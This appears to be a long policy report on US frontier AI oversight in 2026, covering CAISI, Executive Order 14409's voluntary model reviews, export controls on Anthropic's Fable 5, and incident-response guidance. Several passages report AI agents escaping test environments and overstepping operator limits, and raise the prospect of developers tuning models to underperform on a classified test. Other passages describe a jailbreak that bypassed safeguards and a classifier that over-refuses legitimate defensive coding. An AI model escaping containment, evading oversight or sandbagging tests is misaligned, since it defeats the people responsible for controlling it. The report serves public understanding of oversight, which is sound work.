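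AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision, are even harder to test. Sayash Kapoor, who studies agent evaluations, told the Associated Press that an evaluator who checks only whether an agent booked the right flight may miss a serious mistake it made along the way. Evaluators have to examine every step, and there is still no standard process for doing so. A question-and-answer test like DualChem wouldn't catch this kind of failure either.

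### A small budget, no statute and no permanent director

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). On that budget, it has to test models from at least five developers, several of which release new ones every few months, and write guidance for the industry. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

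CAISI also has no permanent basis in law. Some members of Congress had drafted bills to provide one, but none had passed by May 2026, and Congress has passed no frontier AI law since. The administration can therefore change the center's name and instructions without a vote in Congress, and has already done both.

The center's recent directors have left quickly. In April 2026 the administration hired Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as director. He moved across the country and gave up Anthropic equity to take the job, but officials pushed him out after four days. The Washington Post reported that his ties to Anthropic worried people in the White House, which was then in a dispute with the company. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now also the center's acting director.

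Burns's removal also makes the center's hiring problem worse. Many of the people who know how to test frontier models learned how at frontier developers, so an administration that treats that background as disqualifying has fewer experts to choose from. The conflict of interest is real, since people also move from the center to developers. Elizabeth Kelly, who led the center under Biden, later joined Anthropic. But Burns had already given up his equity, a common way to manage such a conflict.

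At some point in 2026 CAISI stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and by August members of Congress were asking why. In November the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center. In October the center still helped write public guidance on incidents. But without its reports on particular systems, a business choosing between two models or a researcher who doubts a developer's safety claims has no government findings to consult.

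The Associated Press contrasts CAISI with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests cars, publishes what it learns and sets national standards. CAISI now does testing but does not publish what it learns or set national standards.

### Independence and closeness to the White House

Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the article doesn't specify the office or what the reporting involves. The center is still formally part of the Commerce Department.

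Critics worry that the White House could alter or tone down findings to suit the AI industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit policy group, wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in institutions with this much influence. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice thinks the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy and executive discretion, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

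Others argue that closeness to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. This argument is serious because CAISI has little of either, and its formal independence has not protected it. Order 14409 gave the final say on covered frontier models to the NSA's director, who both sets the classified standard and applies it (Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026)). In August OpenAI asked the administration to put the Commerce Department's AI specialists at the center of any cybersecurity testing (Khaleej Times' *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet Trump officials about AI safety testing* (2026)). If those specialists had more influence in the White House, they might have won that role without a company asking for it.

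But the promised benefits have not yet appeared. The new reporting line has brought no reported new money for the center, and the clearest known case of White House interest in its staffing led to the loss of a director. The end of public reports makes the arrangement riskier because outsiders cannot tell whether the White House has changed a report. If CAISI published its findings, outsiders could compare them with their own tests and might notice a softened conclusion. Publishing the reports again, with classified details removed, would answer much of the criticism without moving the center away from the people who might fund it.

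Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asks what purpose government testing serves if the largest companies are also hiring outside evaluators. One answer is that CAISI doesn't depend on developers' fees and can use classified information that most private firms cannot. But developers grant CAISI access voluntarily, as they do with outside evaluators. They can limit the access of an outside evaluator whose conclusions they dislike, or stop using it, and no law prevents them from withdrawing their cooperation with CAISI.

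### The October 2026 practices for incidents in training and testing

On October 16, 2026, CAISI, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling cases in which AI agents do things nobody told them to do. That summer, several companies had disclosed that their models escaped test environments. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with limited human supervision. The agencies say it may also apply to businesses that deploy such agents.

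They define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set on the task, or the operator's arrangements for human oversight. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system or its data is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* also makes this distinction. An agent that breaks into another company's computers causes both kinds of incident, but one that makes an unauthorized payment or moves machinery it was not supposed to touch may cause only a control incident.

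The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. They exclude actions that an attacker caused, for example by planting instructions in a web page that the agent reads. In the agencies' terms, the attacker "instructed" the agent, even though its operator did not.

The ten practices fall into five stages:

| Stage | What the agencies ask of companies |
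|---|---|
| Prepare | Give agents only the access they need, restrict their network connections, rehearse responses and bring in outside auditors |
| Detect | Define what each agent may do, set tripwires for agents that go out of bounds, and test the monitors by attacking them |
| Respond | Have policies for shutting agents down, and preserve the model and its environment for investigators |
| Recover | Check that monitoring, logs, network limits and shutdown controls work before restarting |
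| Report | Coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information with the public |

The agencies write that companies should build their security expecting that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". This means that a company should not rely on instructing an agent to stay inside the test environment, or leave a gap open because a human employee would be unlikely to find it. The agencies want companies to start or resume training runs, tests and deployments only when senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk, which leaves the decision with the company, as the testing agreements do.

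### What companies should report, and to whom

Companies must meet any existing legal reporting duties, including those for reporting cybersecurity incidents to CISA. According to a summary by The Vanguard USA, the agencies also ask companies to voluntarily share information on control incidents and near-misses with CAISI and the NSA, and to tell the public about incidents, where appropriate, as early as feasible.

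The October practices partly fill the Accord's gap on incident reporting. If the faulty alarm from the Accord test case missed an agent's attempt to reach the open internet, but a separate barrier stopped the agent, the company would report the near-miss to CAISI and the NSA as well as its own board committee. Officials who heard of similar failures at several companies could then warn the rest.

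Reporting of this kind depends on each company's judgment. An incident has to involve "significant" actions, but the agencies have left a shared severity scale for later and, for now, ask each company to set its own criteria and scoring. Two developers could grade the same event differently, and the one with the more lenient scale would have less to report. A developer that reported nothing would break no rule unless a separate legal duty applied.

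An executive at the security company Mitiga raises another objection in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. He calculates that about half of the incidents that developers disclosed between July and October reached an outside party. None of those victims was training or testing an agent at the time, so the guidance is not written for them. The agencies do tell companies to create a channel for reports from affected outsiders and to coordinate with them after an incident. But the guidance contains little on how a hospital or government department could detect someone else's agent in its own systems. Mitiga would gain from more spending on such detection, but the gap is clear from the agencies' own description of their audience.

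His objection to excluding actions caused by attackers is weaker, because the agencies are separating incidents by cause and existing cybersecurity guidance already covers attacks. A hijacked agent can still do as much damage as one that goes astray by itself. A company also may not know the cause in the first days after an incident, and could delay its report until it does.

NIST also plans to update its main guide to incident response, perhaps with one part on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and another on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. It held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants in May 2026 and announced the resulting report that November in *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). Participants warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond. If they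 are right, automatic shutdown will limit the damage from a single incident more than any incident report, and reports will mainly help other companies avoid the next one.

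## The 2026 order on early government access to new models

CAISI already had testing agreements with five developers when Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. The order brought the security agencies into the review of new models. It also called for the government to help choose which outside organizations could use a powerful model first, so they could fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers had a similar tool.

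Most of the order is about defending computers. It directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where government and industry coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute patches. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for one. The order also directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Only section 3 deals with how developers release their models.

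### One model's path through section 3

Suppose a developer is training a model called Heron, and its own tests suggest that Heron is unusually good at finding software flaws. Under the text in the Federal Register, Heron would go through five steps:

1. The developer asks the government whether Heron is a "covered frontier model". It may decline to ask, and nothing in the order requires it to tell officials that Heron exists.
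2. Agencies test Heron's hacking skills on a classified benchmark. The NSA's director decides whether it passes the classified threshold, after consulting officials who include the national cyber director and the head of CISA. The developer has no vote on this decision, but it can withdraw from the process.
3. If Heron qualifies, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to trusted partners. It may refuse, or offer fewer days.
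4. The developer and the government select the trusted partners, the organizations that will get Heron early. The developer may decline the government's help and choose its first users alone.
5. The developer releases Heron to the public. The order requires no approval and sets no waiting period.

Under the order's text, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a review before public release. A developer that gave the government 30 days and its partners another three weeks would release Heron to the public more than seven weeks after the review began. The order also sets no deadline for the NSA director's decision, which comes before the 30 days.

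Like CAISI, officials acting under section 3 could not block Heron's release without turning to powers from other laws.

A developer that disagreed with the designation would have little recourse. The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that the record is classified and the standard undefined, which limits a developer's ability to challenge the decision. Under Section 5, the order also creates no right that a company could enforce against the government in court. Legally, though, the developer could still withdraw, because the designation imposes no duty.

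### The clause on licensing

Section 3(c) bars reading section 3 as authorizing a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. An agency that cited section 3 as its authority to block Heron's release would contradict the order's text.

The clause limits only section 3, and section 5 preserves the authority that agencies have under other laws. This makes the clause narrower than the administration has suggested. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on the wider release of GPT-5.6, a White House official cited the order as barring mandatory licensing and said of government permission, "No such permission is required or granted." The clause did not prevent the Commerce Department from using its export-control powers against Anthropic ten days after the signing.

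The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that another part of section 3 could outlast the disclaimer. It orders agencies to build a test that can tell when a model has become dangerous, at least for hacking, and a workable licensing system would need such a government test. The center considers this a sturdier foundation than Biden's 2023 order, which used a computing threshold that was easy to apply but only loosely related to what a model can do.

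### How officials and companies bargained over the text

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a limited group of organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview. The model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Officials worried that hackers could use such a model to attack critical networks (WCCB Charlotte's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*).

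That spring, officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a possible order. An early, unsigned draft would have made the review mandatory. A draft in May would have given the government up to 90 days with each model, but Trump abandoned it that month.

There is little evidence about what changed Trump's mind. Tech Jack Solutions repeats reports that OpenAI and Anthropic pushed for a 14-day period, and that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks lobbied Trump directly before he pulled the order, but it marks both claims as unconfirmed.

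The final order set the limit at 30 days. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* calls this the most significant change in the text and a compromise between the administration's national security and anti-regulation factions. Developers release new models every few months, so a 90-day hold could have taken up much of a model's time at the frontier. Making the review voluntary probably mattered more legally, because companies can refuse a voluntary review of any length.

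Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed the result. On the day of the signing, OpenAI published a paper calling for mandatory CAISI testing of the most powerful models before release, as The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* reports. If OpenAI did push for 14 days, it could consistently hold both positions, since a mandatory review can also be quick.

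### The unpublished framework

The order gave agencies until August 1 to design the voluntary framework, and a White House official said on August 3 that they had met the deadline. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)). On August 4, White House staff went over the final version with a larger group that included Meta and Nvidia. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

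Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which cites people briefed on the August 4 meetings. The table compares their account with the order.

| Question | The order's text | The framework, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Which models does it cover? | Models past a classified threshold of cyber capability | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, with neither term clearly defined |
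| Does it cover open models? | The text makes no exception for them | No, and nothing in it restricts them after release |
| How must the government protect a model? | "Appropriate" security and confidentiality | High-security storage, limits on employees' access and detailed access logs |
| Who reviews a model? | The NSA's director decides whether the order covers it | Officials from several offices |
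| Which version should developers share? | The text does not specify | One as close as possible to the public release |
| Who can be a trusted partner? | The text gives no criteria | Unclear, including whether foreign governments qualify |

If a closed model proves dangerous, its developer can switch it off, because the model runs on computers the developer controls. A developer cannot recall an open model once people have downloaded it. A check before release therefore matters most for open models, which the framework leaves out. Including them would have only partly solved this problem, because Chinese companies make many of the strong open models and were never likely to give the NSA early access.

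The preference for nearly finished models lets reviewers see something close to what the public will get, but it leaves the developer less time to fix any problems the reviewers find.

Conner (2026) found in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and the White House does not appear to have released it since.

### Which developers have used it

OpenAI has given the clearest confirmation. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in early September that the administration had reviewed GPT-6 Astra before its release. He called the review a "productive process" and noted that it was voluntary, adding, "But we of course did it" (Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026)).

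Astra was an obvious candidate for designation as a covered frontier model. OpenAI had rated it at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step (OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026)). But that level comes from OpenAI's own safety framework and is not the NSA's threshold. Neither OpenAI nor the government appears to have said whether the NSA's director designated Astra.

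The release followed the order's sequence. On September 3 OpenAI announced that Astra would go first to a limited set of organizations in its Daybreak Access program and then, within days, to paying customers (Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026)). The announcement came 30 days after the August 4 meeting, so a full 30-day review would have had to begin almost immediately after the meeting, or before officials had gone over the final terms with the companies.

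The evidence on Google's Gemini 4 Argon is less definite. When Google announced the model on September 30, it said it was working with the US government to provide access. General release would come only after tests with government agencies and a small group of trusted partners, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google’s most ambitious AI model yet*. This sounds like the framework, but Google also let selected cybersecurity partners, vetted through its own Fairwind program, use Argon from the day of the announcement (Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*). Under the order, the government gets access before the partners do and helps choose them. Google may have given the government access earlier or negotiated a different sequence. Without the framework's text, outsiders can't tell whether either company followed it.

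### A classified threshold and a single judge

Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* contrasts the order with how the government evaluates drugs, vehicles and construction projects that affect the environment. Those systems use some mix of published criteria, public comment and records that courts, journalists or independent experts can eventually examine. Under the order, an intelligence agency makes the most important judgments in secret.

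The comparison is imperfect because a drug company must get approval before it sells a drug, while a frontier developer is free to ignore the NSA. But secrecy makes it harder for developers to decide whether to participate. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that companies left out of the briefing might have to make that decision without seeing the terms. A small developer might not know whether its next model would probably qualify, how officials would protect its trade secrets, or what they would expect after a designation.

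The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets and applies the threshold, leaving no outside party with technical expertise in a position to catch errors. Suppose the benchmark tests a model without the software tools and several attempts that real attackers would give it. The director could set the threshold too high and then correctly find that Heron falls below it. Consulting other officials might expose the mistake, but the order doesn't require any of them to repeat the tests.

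### Choosing trusted partners without public criteria

A bank that gets Heron a month before the public can search its own software for flaws while few attackers have the model, and a security company can build products around it. The order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of infrastructure operators that might benefit from covered frontier models, but it does not guarantee any of them a place among the trusted partners.

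The order also does not stop officials from favoring their friends when they select partners. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned of "potential weaponization against companies that have any sort of conflict" with the administration. Tom's Hardware adds that the Pentagon had already labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation that Anthropic is fighting in court. That dispute suggests that a company on bad terms with the administration should want the selection criteria in writing, though it does not show that officials have misused the selection.

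Foreign governments have the same problem. When the framework was finished, the European Union declined to comment on it, and Britain did not respond to several requests (Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026)).

### Dangers outside the order's scope

The benchmark in section 3 measures only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold. The government might still review such a model, because CAISI tests for biological and chemical risks under its own agreements, but the order would give the government no role in choosing the model's first users.

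The framework's reported definition refers to "national security risks", which could include weapons as well as hacking. If officials read it that way, they have widened the program beyond the benchmark the order describes. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a shift from AI safety, which includes making models behave in line with human values, toward security against threats such as cyberattacks. An agent that hacks well might cross the NSA's threshold, but the order does not call for testing whether the agent stays within its instructions.

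### Whether a developer can refuse

Every step in Heron's path is formally optional, but several developers sell to the government or hope to. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, describes technology companies pitching ideas in August to keep getting federal contracts, while lawmakers criticized the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy. Refusing a review would save a developer at most a few weeks and might put years of government business at risk.

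The Foundation for American Innovation took the June interventions against Anthropic and OpenAI as proof that the program was never voluntary. The interventions are strong evidence that officials can hold back a model. Because the framework did not exist until August, they are weaker evidence about whether it is voluntary. However, OpenAI linked its own case to the framework, saying that it accepted the limited preview of GPT-5.6 while it worked with the administration on the order's framework and a "repeatable process" for later releases (The National (2026)).

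No frontier developer is publicly known to have refused a review under the finished framework, so the consequences of refusing are unknown. Meta is a partial comparison. It was the only holdout from CAISI's testing agreements in June, and officials still included it in the August meeting. This suggests that declining one voluntary arrangement does not automatically exclude a company from the next, but it offers little evidence of how officials would treat a developer that refused to share a model as capable as Astra.

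### The case for secrecy and two proposed repairs

Officials have said little publicly about why they are withholding the framework. The order classifies the benchmark and threshold but not the framework itself, and a White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

Parts of the secrecy are easier to justify. A developer that knew the test questions could train a model to do badly on them and avoid designation. Foreign intelligence services could learn from the threshold which kinds of attack worry the NSA most. A description of how agencies store unreleased models would help a thief, and the Congressional Research Service warns that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems could make those systems a target.

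These reasons support keeping the test questions, the exact threshold and the storage arrangements secret, but not how a developer applies, how long a determination takes or what qualifies a hospital as a trusted partner. Officials could publish that information without revealing how to pass or fail the test.

In October the Federation of American Scientists proposed two changes that would keep the benchmark classified. The first would use federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors. These centers have secure facilities and experience with AI and cybersecurity, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

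This would let a second group of experts catch a bad test. But the assessors would be less independent of the NSA, whose judgment they would be checking, than of the developers, because the NSA is part of the Pentagon, which would choose the assessors and already funds their work. The federation accepts that another assessor would add time and cost. If the assessment took place before the designation, any delay would add to the 30 days.

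Its second proposal is for NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organization does. A water utility could then see whether it qualified, and a rejected company could compare itself with those officials chose. This proposal is easier to carry out than the first because it requires no new assessors and reveals nothing about the benchmark. Officials could still favor a friendly company that met the criteria, but would find it harder to justify choosing one that did not.

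## Binding powers used case by case: export controls and defense purchasing

Developers can lawfully refuse every request in Order 14409, but federal agencies also have binding powers over companies. In 2026, officials used two of them on Anthropic: the Commerce Department's control over exports and the Pentagon's authority to exclude risky suppliers from defense work. Congress did not have the release of AI models in mind when it wrote the laws behind these powers.

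In a typical case, an agency takes broad authority that Congress granted for another purpose and applies it to one company, by letter or announcement, without first writing a rule for the whole industry. The company complies because defiance could bring penalties or drive away customers, and then asks what it would take to get the restriction lifted. These talks settle most of what the company has to do. Sometimes the bargaining comes first, and the agency turns to its legal power when the talks fail.

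### Fable 5 and Mythos 5, day by day

Anthropic built Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its cyberdefense program. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the company's own chronology, and *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (Mayer Brown, 2026) describes the government's letters.

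- June 9: Anthropic released both models.
- June 12: At 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He barred the company from giving any foreign national access to either model without a license, including foreign nationals who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.
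- June 26: Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. Fable 5 stayed off.
- June 30: The department withdrew the controls on both models.
- July 1: Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide.

The June 26 exemption let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. For everyone else, the outage stopped developers' automated work partway through, and companies hurried to substitute rival models, some of them cheaper Chinese ones, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon*. Lawyers at Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the government's action the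 first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

### The evidence and Amazon's part

The trouble began after researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

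Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly also discussed the matter with US officials, though his concerns were about frontier models in general, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems*. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, would not confirm that Jassy had raised the issue. S&P Global (2026) quotes Kessler as saying the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks.

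Anthropic saw little of that evaluation. In his letter, Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the evening the letter arrived, Anthropic complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

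Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed Amazon's report with the government and ran the same tasks on other models. Anthropic says that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one exploit. If that is right, attackers could still do the same things with other models after Fable 5 was switched off.

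Officials gave a more alarming account, reported in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. They said Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave Fable 5 users access to the full cyber abilities of Mythos 5. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the flaw, but it named the models it tested, so others can repeat the comparison if they obtain Amazon's report. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* partly supports Anthropic's account, calling it odd that the capabilities in the report were, by all accounts, not cutting-edge. Officials do not appear to have published any test that supports their version.

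Kessler told the House committee that assessing models was a job for CAISI, not his own bureau. Anthropic, the only public source for this assessment, says CAISI's researchers tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That finding is hard to reconcile with an emergency ban, although strong safeguards can still have one serious flaw.

### Two accounts of the Friday phone calls

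Each side blames the other for the escalation. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts Sacks's version, in which the administration asked Anthropic to fix the vulnerability or pull the model, Anthropic refused, and export controls were a reluctant last resort. A senior official accused the company of "recklessness". Another person familiar with the calls told Fox Business that Anthropic had said its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached.

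A source close to Anthropic denied any retreat and said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. According to the source, officials gave no details in the first call and asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and the company never refused to fix anything.

Both accounts could be largely true. Anthropic may have been willing to fix a flaw once someone identified it, but unwilling to withdraw its main product within an hour and a half without knowing why. Bove cites a Politico report that Amodei resisted requests to pull Fable 5 voluntarily. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* repeats an official's claim that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

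Officials first asked for a voluntary withdrawal and, when they didn't get it, apparently issued a binding order the same day. Several of Fox Business' sources also said the government had told Anthropic that this release would be the first test case for the voluntary process in Order 14409.

### Whether access to a model is an export

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, which the Bureau of Industry and Security can use to tell a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a license to export a particular item. There is no public comment period. Before June 2026, the bureau had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

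The letter cited two authorities. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that applies when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But the letter required a license for every foreign person, even a Canadian accountant using Fable 5 to check a spreadsheet, and the firm calls a requirement that broad unprecedented on these grounds.

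A more basic question is whether using a model counts as an export. When a customer sends Fable 5 a question, the weights stay on Anthropic's servers and the customer receives only an answer. Giving a foreign engineer the weights is a much clearer case, because export law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). A control limited to the weights would have reached some of Anthropic's employees but not its ordinary customers.

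But the department itself said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on the bureau's website, that remote access to cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that members did not think existing law already covered it.

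The government has two possible replies. The first concerns distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers to a huge number of questions. If foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities this way, giving them access to it is a little like giving them the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* counters with a comparison to ordinary software. The regulations do not treat releasing a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, even though an engineer can, with effort, work backward from it to something like its source code.

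The second reply is that some of a model's answers are themselves controlled technology. The regulations cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, which might include tools for cyberattacks. Rozenshtein finds this arguable, but Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole. To justify that, the department would have to argue that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to keep dangerous answers from foreign users, and that argument again depends on the unpublished evidence.

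Rozenshtein concludes that the legal framework was at least plausible on its face, while the Harvard essay calls it novel and uncertain. The Harvard essay's view seems more accurate for ordinary customers, because the department had consistently said that remote access was not an export.

No court has decided whether the department exceeded its authority. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing that it had, but dropped the case after the controls ended (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026). Officials can therefore send the next company a similar letter, and that company will have no ruling to cite against it.

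Using export law also produced a remedy that did not match the danger. An American criminal with a working jailbreak can do as much harm as a foreign one. If Anthropic had been able to verify its users' citizenship and residency status, it could have complied fully with the letter and still left the flaw open to every citizen and permanent resident in the United States.

### The questions from Congress

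On June 18, Democratic Representatives Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and Republican Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin wrote to Lutnick. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked the department twelve questions and requested answers by June 26. Several questions were about the law, including whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires before officials identify an emerging technology and, if not, why it thought it could skip that process.

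Others asked about fairness to the company, including whether other public models had the same capability and whether the department had tested them against the same standard. They also asked whether the department had told Anthropic the facts behind its concern and given the company a chance to fix the problem, what it would take to lift the requirement, and who would decide.

Kessler testified in July that the directive had not gone through an interagency review. He said none was required because "is informed" letters do not follow the process for license applications, which involves the State, Defense and Energy departments. When a Republican member asked about the agency's policies, Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", though he also expected the government to write more rules on frontier releases.

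In August, senators asked the administration to explain the public process and standards it uses, or intends to use, to decide when a model is dangerous enough to restrict (Senator Gillibrand's office, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). They requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under George W. Bush, criticized the episode as "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". He had thought the Biden administration's proposed AI rules were flawed and too complex, but at least predictable. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government lacks both a standard process for judging a model's risks and proportionate remedies for the problems it finds. In June it had no intermediate option, such as setting a deadline for repairs or ordering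 a block on one kind of request.

### What Anthropic agreed to

The department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity, according to a letter from Lutnick that Reuters saw. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments (Sobhan 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

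Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Some security professionals had already complained that Fable 5 refused legitimate defensive work.

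The company published four broader commitments of its own:

1. For models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it will give government evaluators expanded early access to the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help them.
2. It will quickly tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share new safeguards so that the government can test them.
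3. It will set up teams for joint research with the government and provide computing power for government testing.
4. It will work with officials and competitors toward a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others are also drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily someone could discover it. By Anthropic's account of the June incident, Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure. If officials had accepted such a scale in advance, both sides could have discussed the technique's severity rather than each other's attitude.

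Some of the four commitments extend work that Anthropic had been doing with the government for nearly two years, so the directive did not produce all of them. But Anthropic made at least part of its pledge while its best product, Fable 5, was switched off. Lutnick was already citing the company's promise to cooperate on "protocols and standards and releases" on June 26, when Fable 5 was still off. Anthropic also knows that the department may decide it has broken a commitment without any published test for a breach. The commitments are still voluntary, but the penalty for breaking them is much clearer than any penalty for breaking the Accord.

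Anthropic's complaint was about procedure. It wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The company has not objected to government control as such, and days before the letter, Amodei had called for the government to have the power to block models that third-party assessors found unacceptably risky.

### OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6

On June 26, the day Lutnick let Mythos 5 return to trusted partners, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners. It had previewed the model's capabilities to the government and shared the partners' names with officials. The company called the restriction a short-term step and the strongest path to wider availability in the coming weeks.

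OpenAI wrote in the same announcement that this way of granting access should not "become the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, developers, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. Altman posted that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". Axios reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic were pressing the administration to replace case-by-case reviews with a codified process.

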